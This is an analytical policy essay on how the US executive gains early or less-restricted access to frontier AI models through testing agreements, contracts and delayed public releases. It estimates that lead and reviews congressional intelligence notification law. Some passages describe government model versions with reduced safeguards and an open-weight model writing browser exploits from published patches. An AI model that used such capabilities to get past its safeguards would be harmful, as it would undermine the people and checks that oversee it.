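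Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to look for holes in Fable 5's safeguards, so the directive was not punishment for refusing to be tested. This weakens the theory that the directive was meant to force companies into the testing scheme. But it is unlikely to reassure developers, because it means a company can cooperate fully and still lose its product three days after launch.

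No company is publicly known to have turned the scheme down, so it is uncertain what would happen to one that did. The Brennan Center describes a case where the 30 days run out while officials and a developer still disagree about whether a model is safe. The developer could apparently go ahead, but would risk legal and financial retaliation. A small developer with no federal contracts might take that risk, but a company that is preparing to sell shares, has a dispute with the Pentagon in court, and has already had its best models switched off by the Commerce Secretary would probably wait.

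Ropes & Gray expects pressure to grow even without threats, since voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the standard everyone has to meet. Secrecy makes this worse for the companies, because each has to negotiate without knowing what the others have agreed to, and none can point to a published rule when an official asks for more than the order allows.

Anthropic responded to the directive by asking for legislation. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so. Such a law would take away the freedom to refuse that companies have on paper. In return, companies would know the rules, and one that thought an official was favouring its rivals could go to court.

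## How permission to test becomes exclusive use

Evaluators ask a model questions to learn about the model, while users ask because they want the answers. The questions themselves can be identical. Suppose an NSA tester measures how well a new model hacks by giving it the software from a popular office router and asking it to find a way in. A colleague who wants to spy on a foreign ministry that uses the same router would type the same request. The model would do the same work for both, but the tester would record a score and the colleague would keep the flaw.

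The same credentials work for both testing a model and using it, because a password or digital key lets its holder send requests without limiting what they are for. Even an honest test can produce something worth keeping. A realistic hacking test uses real software, and any flaw the model finds is still in that software after the agency has given the model back.

The June order doesn't separate testing from deployment. A law could do so, though a password can't. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that agencies should need Congress's approval before they deploy AI in the work most open to abuse, such as domestic intelligence. He would let them test and develop systems without approval, so that they have something definite to propose. But he warns that Congress would have to define "testing and development" carefully, or agencies could use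 the exemption to avoid seeking approval.

### A tester keeps the model for its own work

The most direct route is for an agency to keep using a model after the test. The NSA's British counterparts have said they have Anthropic's Mythos through the country's testing body, the AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though it is not clear what they do with it. Something similar could happen in Washington. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. An NSA analyst could therefore work with an unreleased model under an agreement the Commerce Department had signed.

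The NSA's use of Mythos is the best-documented case of agency use, although the NSA reportedly got access as one of Anthropic's early partners. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to around 40 organisations, most of which used it to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic named only 12 of them. Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using the model, and one said the agency was among the unnamed recipients.

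The NSA then widened its use of Mythos. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from June that the agency first ran Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's systems for weaknesses, and then began exploring offensive operations. Anthropic's engineers were helping NSA officials use the model and build custom applications. It was unclear whether anyone had used Mythos in a live operation.

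All this took about two months, which is good reason to expect an agency with a capable model to keep finding new uses for it. Anthropic knew about the work and was helping, so this is not evidence that the NSA abused a testing agreement. Most of the details come from unnamed sources. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that the Defense Department has acknowledged only that it uses Mythos to find vulnerabilities. Members of the House committee that Anthropic briefed in May, with a live demonstration, were still asking whether the government used the model.

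An inspector general checking whether testers had kept a model would start with the access logs that the unpublished August rules reportedly require. Requests made after the agency finished its assessment, or by analysts outside the testing team, would be suspicious. A request that named a real foreign target would be conclusive. If the agency held its own copy of the model, the inspector would also need to check that nobody had duplicated it.

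### A government version with fewer safeguards

Testers have a good reason to want a model without safeguards: if it refuses every dangerous request, they can't find out what it would do for someone who got past the refusals. NIST confirmed in May that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Government testers therefore routinely handle versions that ordinary customers can't buy. NIST did not say what happens to those versions after a test.

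Companies also make versions of their models for agencies to use in their daily work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive claims that his company was the first to supply custom models to national-security customers (Amodei, 2026). He lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the government's uses of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, but doesn't describe how the custom versions differ from the public ones.

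A government version can also be more restricted than the original. In April the White House budget office emailed Cabinet departments, including Defense, Treasury and Justice, about access to Mythos. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wrote that officials were working with companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He gave no timetable and did not promise that any department would get it, according to the Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. If the plan had gone ahead in that form, the NSA would have had the Preview while the Justice Department had a more restricted version, creating a capability gap within the executive as well as between it and everyone else.

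To prove that an agency has a less restricted version, someone would have to give the same dangerous requests to that version and the public one and count the refusals from each. Outside researchers can't do this because they have only the public version. A congressional committee could learn most of what such a test would show by asking each developer for a list of the versions it has supplied to the government and the safeguards it removed from each.

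### Contracts that allow any lawful use

An agency may already have a capable model under a contract that forbids some of the uses it wants. It can then ask the company to allow any legal use. If the company agrees, the agency may use the model in ways that the company's terms forbid to other customers, even those with the same model.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, made this demand of Anthropic in early 2026. Claude was already running on the military's classified networks, but Anthropic barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Fortune (2026) reported that these limits were set both in the contract and in safeguards built into the models. The department wanted the contract terms and the safeguards removed.

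Amodei refused on 26 February. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work and thought autonomous weapons might one day be critical to defence, but he considered current models too unreliable to control them. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow this kind of surveillance.

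Hours before Amodei's statement, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But it would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. He had a point, since voters can't remove a supplier, and Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the department. However, Parnell's assurance didn't resolve the main disagreement, because it covered illegal surveillance and Amodei's example was legal.

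The department threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to serve national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose the label, which the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. The label barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and required military contractors to remove its software from that work. Courts have since split over the label, and an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

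A company's contract would show whether it has agreed to any lawful use. But the full text of the Pentagon's classified agreements with Google and OpenAI is not public, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. An investigator would also need the logs to find out what the agency did, since the contract would show only what it was allowed to do.

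The NSA was ready to accept narrower terms than the Pentagon was. Its draft contract with Anthropic in May reportedly ruled out work on Americans' data and left out the words "any lawful use". The White House wanted to use that contract as a template for other companies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*.

### A public version that comes late, weaker or not at all

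An agency can also gain exclusive access without doing anything new, if the company holds the model back from everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April, on its own initiative. Curry reported that in early June the company was planning a wider release with some of the hacking ability scaled back. The public then got Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to selected users, including some at the NSA. Each decision had a plausible safety reason, but together they gave some NSA staff a head start of about two months and then a less restricted model.

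Release dates will show that a model came late, and comparing test scores from before and after release may show that the company weakened it. But a delay to protect hospitals looks the same from outside as a delay to preserve a spy agency's advantage. Investigators would need to know who asked for the delay, what reason they gave, and whether it ended once the repairs were finished. They would also need evidence that an agency was using the model for its own work in the meantime. OpenAI has confirmed that it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but nobody has shown that an agency exploited those weeks.

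### Rival departments and a supplier that refused

In April 2026 the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security, while the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using them. An administration official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that there was progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon. The official also said that every other agency wanted Anthropic's models. The Energy Department, for instance, was worried about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid and had little interest in an argument over autonomous weapons.

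Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from 29 April, described draft White House guidance that would let agencies adopt Mythos despite Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In May, The Decoder relayed a New York Times report that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved continued supply to the NSA because the agencies were short of the newest chips and Mythos could run on older ones. The split within the government lasted into September, when the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. He was responding to remarks Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made the day before, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

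Export controls from Lutnick's department cut off some NSA analysts' access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had also lost Mythos. They had been authorised to use it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for early users. Another person thought the agency could still use earlier versions under older arrangements. The NSA's access thus depended on permissions that people outside the agency could withdraw, though a copy running on its own classified network would be harder to take away.

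These rivalries make it harder for the executive to act together, but they are an unreliable check. The departments disagreed about a supplier, and none of them was trying to protect Congress or the public from an executive with better AI. A president who cared enough could settle the dispute with an order.

Anthropic's refusal achieved more, though it also had limits. The company gave up a $200 million contract, kept both of its restrictions, and three months later was close to a deal with the NSA that would protect Americans' data. It could refuse because its models were so good. During the dispute, a defence official told Axios that talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good".

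But the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. It signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and by June it was testing their models as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals also began calling small defence start-ups. One company's refusal will hold an agency back only while that company's model is clearly better or its competitors refuse as well. More than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits on the military's use of Gemini, Fortune reported.

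### A single government project

A supplier can refuse because it owns the model. If the government ran the only frontier project, it would have exclusive access from the start, with no supplier able to refuse.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the government would start a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and, soon afterwards, superintelligence. AGI means AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected some form of the project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He did not think the government would have to nationalise the AI companies. It might work with them as it does with Boeing, or they might merge into a joint venture more or less voluntarily.

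He thought that only the government could protect the models from Chinese spies, and that start-ups were not equipped to make the hardest safety decisions. He also argued that a chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders already restrain a government that has nuclear weapons.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak because an AI system, unlike a bomb, might replace the officer who could refuse an order. O'Keefe argues that soldiers and civil servants check a president partly because they have their own values and can be prosecuted, and that AI systems built to obey would have no such reasons to resist. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would require speed and secrecy, so the public would have no say in it.

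In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported. The commission had something less drastic in mind than the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) made the security case more bluntly, asserting that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

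Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that a government project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. The estimate assumes that the government pools private computing power and spends a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. If the project used the private sector's chips, no outsider could build a comparable model, and Congress would have no second model against which to check the government's answers.

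No such project was publicly known in December 2026, and several private companies were still competing at the frontier. The government came closest in February, when it threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. Fortune's AI editor speculated that carrying out the threat would have been "a sort of soft nationalization", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. He was right that the security agencies would become heavily involved, but so far they have used testing, contracts and export controls and have not merged the companies.

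Public ownership also has supporters with different motives. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want models that serve democratic values instead of profits. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to oligarchs controlling what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. On the other side, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control and ownership, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

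Nationalising an AI company would put someone in government in charge of it. Unless Congress gave that job to a body outside the president's control, the executive would own the company and get first access to every new model. This would be true even if the company operated openly and intelligence agencies did not run it.

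## How large the executive's lead is and how long it lasts

An agency that gets a model first has a lead until everyone else gets the same model. If it also has a version with fewer restrictions, it keeps a lead for as long as others have only the restricted one. Some NSA staff had both advantages with Mythos.

### Calculating the time lead

A simple formula gives the average size of a time lead:

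lead = rate of progress × delay

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many standard tests into one score, on a scale where GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. At that rate, the best score would rise by about 1.2 points (14 × 30/365) over the 30 days in the June order, and by about 3.5 points over the 90 days in the version Trump rejected.

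These differences are small. Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so a lead of 1.2 points would be too small to distinguish from measurement error. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day in July 2026, and they scored 161, 159 and 156. A congressional office using the weakest version would have been 5 points behind the strongest, a larger gap than a 90-day wait would normally create.

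But progress comes in jumps, and the formula averages them out. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, 5 points above the previous high. If an agency had received that model 30 days before everyone else, it would have been 5 points ahead for those 30 days, a lead equal to more than four months of average progress, and would then have had no lead. Progress of 14 points a year amounts to about 2.8 such jumps, so with 30 days of early access each time, the agency would be well ahead for roughly 84 days of the year and have no lead for the rest.

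Any software flaw that the agency finds in those weeks can outlast them, since it stays useful until somebody repairs it.

### If progress speeds up

If AI improves twice as fast, a 30-day lead is equal to 2.3 points and a 90-day lead to 6.9. Some evidence suggests this is already happening. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models. It concluded in November that Anthropic had been improving its models on well-defined tasks faster since October 2025 than in the previous year and a half, with a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace and a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current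 speed-up.

The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. For a government that receives models from every leading developer, 1.4 may be the better figure, and 30 days would then be worth only 1.6 points. Outsiders can't determine which figure is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

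Epoch's scores are also consistent with a faster pace. The record rose by 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, or about 27 points a year. But that rate depends heavily on Fable 5.2's score, which Bogaart and colleagues caution is a single data point. The score is near the top of the range that the older trend allowed for.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI may have to speed up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold to double the company's overall progress. Progress rises more slowly than researchers' speed because they also need computing power to test their ideas, and each new improvement is harder to find than the last. She thinks the speed-up could compound as better models make the researchers faster. If so, a 30-day head start would become more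 valuable with each new model, even if the rule stayed the same.

In the extreme case, AI does all the work of AI research. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate about a 40% chance that this would fit at least three years of progress into four months or less, which is at least nine times the normal speed. They put the chance of fitting in ten years or more at about 10%. The table converts each pace into points, assuming that a normal year of progress is worth 14 points.

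| Pace of progress | Lead from 30 days | Lead from 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Twice as fast | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Three years in four months | 10 | 31 |

A 31-point lead is roughly the distance between Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024. A lead that large would give an executive a very different advantage over its legislature than a lead of a point or two. But the 40% figure comes from putting a judgement into a simple model of how research works, and it applies only once AI can do the research unaided. One commenter on the LessWrong forum version complained that the post greatly understates how crude the forecast is. The figure is still a reason not to assume that a 30-day window will always be harmless.

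### Why the public waits longer than 30 days

The order's 30 days end when trusted partners receive a model, so the public's wait also depends on how long those partners have it before its public release. If that took another 60 days, the public would get the model 90 days after the government. Congress and the courts would wait just as long, unless they were included as trusted partners.

In 2026, the public waited about two months for a model comparable to Mythos Preview, a wait equal to a little over 2 points under the formula, and about two weeks for GPT-5.6, equal to about half a point. Fable 5's removal in June showed that release does not always end the wait.

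The maximum lead is also longer than these waits if the government sees a model early in its development, though officials have reportedly encouraged companies to wait until a model is nearly finished.

### The permission lead

The permission lead is harder to express in points. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the difference between them is in their safeguards. When those safeguards flagged a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Customers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal for flagged requests unless they had set up the older model as a fallback.

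Opus 4.8 scores about 5 points below Fable 5 on Epoch's index. Losing 5 points on 8% of tasks is an average loss of about 0.4 points, which is less than the loss from a two-week delay. But the loss falls entirely on flagged requests, so the average is misleading. Someone using the model to break into networks would trigger the safeguards constantly, while someone drafting a bill would probably trigger them very rarely.

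The permission lead is therefore largest in hacking, where spy agencies most want it. A president who wanted help with a speech, a legal argument or a campaign plan would gain little from using Mythos 5 instead of Fable 5. A contract that let an agency analyse purchased data about Americans, when other customers could not, would matter more politically, though capability indexes would not measure it.

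This kind of lead has already lasted much longer than 30 days. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that in November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but kept its less restricted counterpart, Mythos, for vetted groups. Five months after the first pair of models came out, the public still had only the more restricted version.

### Developers, rivals and open models

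Developers' own staff have a new model before the executive does, and sometimes outside researchers do too. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. The executive's lead is over Congress, the courts and the public, but not over the companies that supply it.

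Competition between those companies keeps the gaps between their best models small. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra at one point scored 166, Fable 5.1 scored 164, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, scored 162. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were tied at the top of the index. These small gaps help the public a lot when a delay affects only one company. While Fable 5 was switched off in June, anyone could still pay for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point lower.

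Competition does much less to shorten the government's lead if every leading developer gives the government the same head start. When a rival releases a model that matches the one the NSA is testing, the NSA may already have that rival's next model as well. The government's lead over the public then stays the same length, however many companies compete. Granting Kosiba's wish for access to "all the models" would therefore remove most of the protection that competition offers.

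Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reportedly fall outside the testing scheme, and nobody can withdraw a copy once people have it. The leading ones come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 when it came out in July 2026, a level an American model had first reached about four and a half months earlier. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about seven months behind by the same measure. The gap looks smaller on some tests. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, and David Sacks called its performance "concerning".

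A lag of four to seven months is too long to affect a 30-day time lead, which ends when the American model goes on sale, but it matters for the permission lead, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves. Epoch's researchers tested this kind of catching up by giving GLM 5.3, a later open-weight model, published security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users' computers. The model built attacks on six recent versions of the browser without human help, for about $1,000 each, though the researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome.

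Working backwards from a repair is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, the ability that alarmed people about Mythos in April. Still, the result suggests that a government's permission lead in hacking shrinks within a year or so unless its own models keep improving. They probably will, in which case the agency would always be several months ahead of people using open models, even though no particular ability would stay exclusive for long.

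### Slow adoption

These calculations cover only the models, not how agencies put them to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a better model changes little until people build products around it and organisations change how they work. Electric motors took decades to raise factory output, because owners first had to redesign their factories. On this view, an agency would gain very little from getting a model a month early, since it would spend most of that month working out what to do with it.

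Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A few extra points on an index may therefore make little difference to an office's output. Government agencies also tend to change slowly, and in May the NSA and the CIA lacked the chips to make full use of the models they could already get.

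The main reply is that a small group can adopt a model faster than a whole society can. A few dozen analysts with a budget and a willing boss can start using one within days. Davidson and Houlden were concerned with the speed of research, but Davidson and colleagues make the related point that AI companies could have the resources to run millions of copies of a human-level system by 2030, each thinking many times faster than a person. Whoever directed those copies would not need to persuade thousands of civil servants to change their habits. The NSA reportedly widened its use of Mythos quickly, which is a modest real example of fast adoption.

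The institutions that supervise an agency cannot easily speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares rapid technical change to a world where people are awake for less than two hours a day. It mentions that American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A congressional hearing or a court case can easily take longer to arrange than the 30-day window.

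Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that adoption matters more than a few weeks' earlier access. But this makes the executive's lead small only if the executive adopts AI as slowly as everyone else. An agency that has already connected one model to its databases and trained its staff can swap in the next one quickly. If the agency starts using new models at once, while a congressional committee gets them 30 days later and then needs a year to approve and learn to use them, the committee would be about 13 months behind. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of about 15 points, and giving the committee the models on the same day as the agency would reduce it by just over one point.

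## What Congress may see under the intelligence-committee rules

A congressional committee can supervise the NSA even if the agency has better AI, provided someone tells the committee what the agency is doing. Several provisions of federal law require such disclosure, and Congress designed them for human spies, deniable operations and secret weapons. Executive-branch lawyers decide what kind of activity a particular use of a frontier model counts as, and that decision determines whether Congress hears about it and which members do.

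### The duty to inform

The general rule, 50 U.S.C. 3091 of the National Security Act, requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated" one. Notice of an important plan should therefore come before the agency acts. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly. Under the same section, an agency does not need the committees' approval to begin an activity.

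Section 3092 puts a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies. It also requires them to provide material about intelligence activities, including their legal basis, when either committee requests it. This second duty may be more useful for AI. A committee could ask the NSA for a list of every unreleased model it holds and the logs of who used each one, and the agency could not reply that the matter was too minor to report. This depends on the committee knowing enough to make the request.

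The wording gives agencies some discretion over what they report. Neither section defines "significant", so the NSA initially decides whether using a new model to sort intercepted calls is a reportable event or a routine software upgrade. Section 3092 also requires reporting only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Agencies cannot withhold information just because it is classified, since section 3091 stops them from treating a report to the committees as an unauthorised disclosure.

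Members of both parties complain that the duty is not always met. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), five Republicans object that President Biden's intelligence director never told Congress about changes in support to Israel during the Gaza war. The full committee also says it has not received timely notice when agencies declassify secrets.

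Committees can also learn what agencies are doing from the budget, since agencies must justify their spending each year, but this works imperfectly. The House's intelligence bill for 2027 describes the amount missing from the agencies' budget documents as "significant", according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. A model that a company lends for testing might not appear in a budget, because the agency has not bought it.

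### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

Stricter rules apply to covert action, which 50 U.S.C. 3093 defines as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president must approve each operation in a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign-policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can approve the operation first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The president must normally send the finding to both intelligence committees before the operation starts.

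In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may instead tell only the Gang of Eight. These are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Each party always has four of the eight seats, so some of the opposition are always told. The president must give reasons for the restriction, and after 180 days must either open the finding to all the committees' members or explain why it should stay restricted. In the meantime, the other members are entitled to know that a restricted finding exists and to receive a general description of it.

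A president who gives no advance notice to anyone must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute sets no specific deadline.

The Gang of Eight rule covers only covert action. On other sensitive matters, agencies have long briefed just the four leaders of the intelligence committees, a custom that no statute provides for. An agency that wanted few people to know about a new model would probably use that custom.

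### Programmes that belong to the military

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and its director also commands the military's hackers at Cyber Command. The NSA therefore reports some of its secrets to committees other than the intelligence committees.

The defence department calls its most closely held projects special access programmes, and a top-secret clearance alone is not enough to learn about them. Under 10 U.S.C. 119, the defence secretary must report on them every year to the armed services and appropriations committees. A new programme cannot start until those committees have had 30 days' notice. If the secretary decides that including a programme in the report would harm national security, he can leave it out and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

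Congress has classed clandestine cyber operations by the armed forces as traditional military activity, so they fall outside the definition of covert action and have their own notification rule. The Defense Department must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after any operation that counts as sensitive.

The split causes problems even without AI. In August, the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that barriers between military and intelligence special access programmes in space "impede oversight", and insisted on an annual briefing with no restrictions. In its public report, the committee made no such demand about AI models, although a model used by both NSA analysts and Cyber Command crosses the same boundary.

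### Who may read the reports

Members of Congress are eligible to see classified information without a security clearance because they hold elected office. House members must first swear an oath of secrecy, and an agency can still argue that a particular member has no need to know. Congressional staff need clearances, and the executive branch carries out the background checks, so it has some influence over how quickly a committee can bring in somebody who understands machine learning.

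The Senate Intelligence Committee recommended faster clearances, or one-time permission to hear specific secrets, for leading AI companies and researchers, so that agencies could warn them about foreign spies. A congressional committee could use the same approach to bring in a university researcher for a week. The Senate committee also wants annual figures, going back to 2017, on people who received classified intelligence without the standard vetting.

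Members outside the intelligence committees depend on those committees' rules for access to classified material. Subject to the Senate committee's procedures, any senator may ask to read the classified annex to its bill, which details secret programmes and their funding. Formal access can be of little use if members are not told about it. In 2011 the Justice Department prepared a paper on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records for all members to read before they voted to renew the law behind it, but the House committee did not tell the rest of the House that the paper was available.

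The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has many of the technical staff that the committees lack. But it cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and the spy agencies' own directive lets them withhold information about their core work. The GAO has more success when the intelligence committees involve it. In August the Senate committee ordered a GAO audit of how spy agencies help to vet Chinese applicants for student and research visas. The committee could order a similar audit of the NSA's handling of unreleased models, though the NSA could still resist parts of it.

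### One model, several uses

Suppose the NSA holds a classified version of a frontier model that nobody outside the government can use. The table gives the notification rules for five things officials might do with it.

| Use of the model | Notice required | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing intercepted messages | In advance if "significant", otherwise on request | Both intelligence committees |
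| Hacking a foreign ministry to steal documents | The same | Both intelligence committees |
| Secretly sabotaging a foreign factory and denying it | Written finding, normally in advance | Both intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight |
| A sensitive military cyber attack | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees |
| Advising the White House on domestic policy | None under these laws | Nobody |

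Analysis is the easiest of these to leave unreported. An agency might replace an old model with one that reads intercepts ten times faster and treat the change as an upgrade to something the committees already know about. No single day's work would look significant, but the agency could become much better at searching people's communications.

Who is told about a hacking operation depends on its purpose and on which agency carries it out. Stealing a ministry's documents is not covert action, because section 3093 excludes activities whose primary purpose is to gather intelligence. Breaking the ministry's computers is covert action if the CIA does it deniably, and may be a traditional military activity if Cyber Command does it. The model could do the same work in each case, so no committee would see everything it did. These rules also apply to operations, so an agency does not have to report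 that a model has found a thousand new flaws unless it considers the discovery significant.

Under these rules, Congress would see nothing of the model's use for domestic advice. An aide to the president might ask the model for the best legal argument for withholding money that Congress has approved, and then for replies to every question a committee might ask. This is neither intelligence about foreigners nor action abroad. If NSA staff typed the questions, the agency might be exceeding its authority, and the duty to report illegal activities would apply. But the officials responsible for reporting the work would be the ones who had decided it was lawful. If White House staff used the model themselves, an intelligence agency would only have to lend it to them.

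Other committees could investigate, using their general power to demand documents and testimony. But they would need to suspect something first, and presidents usually resist handing over advice they have received.

Section 609 of the Senate's intelligence bill would complicate this case by limiting the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, and four Republican colleagues want to keep spy agencies out of domestic affairs, and a firm ban on such work would be better than a report about it. But the narrower definition could also help an official argue that advice on a domestic bill isn't intelligence and is therefore outside the intelligence committees' remit. That argument might fail, since the duty to inform the committees refers to "intelligence activities", a looser phrase.

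### Senator Rockefeller's letter

In July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney and the heads of the CIA and NSA told a handful of congressional leaders about a programme that collected Americans' communications without warrants. One of them, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Cheney by hand that same day. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms and released it in December 2005, after The New York Times revealed the programme.

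Rockefeller had been informed, but he could do very little with the information. He was not allowed to ask a lawyer whether the programme was legal or an engineer whether it worked as described.

The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, replied in 2005 that Rockefeller had never objected in the briefings, and that a senator has plenty of ways to put pressure on an administration and should not feign helplessness. Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have asked for wider briefings, opposed funding in the classified bill or asked the committee to invoke a procedure that lets the Senate disclose secrets over a president's objection. But a senator who tries any of these has to persuade colleagues who may not be allowed to know what the dispute is about.

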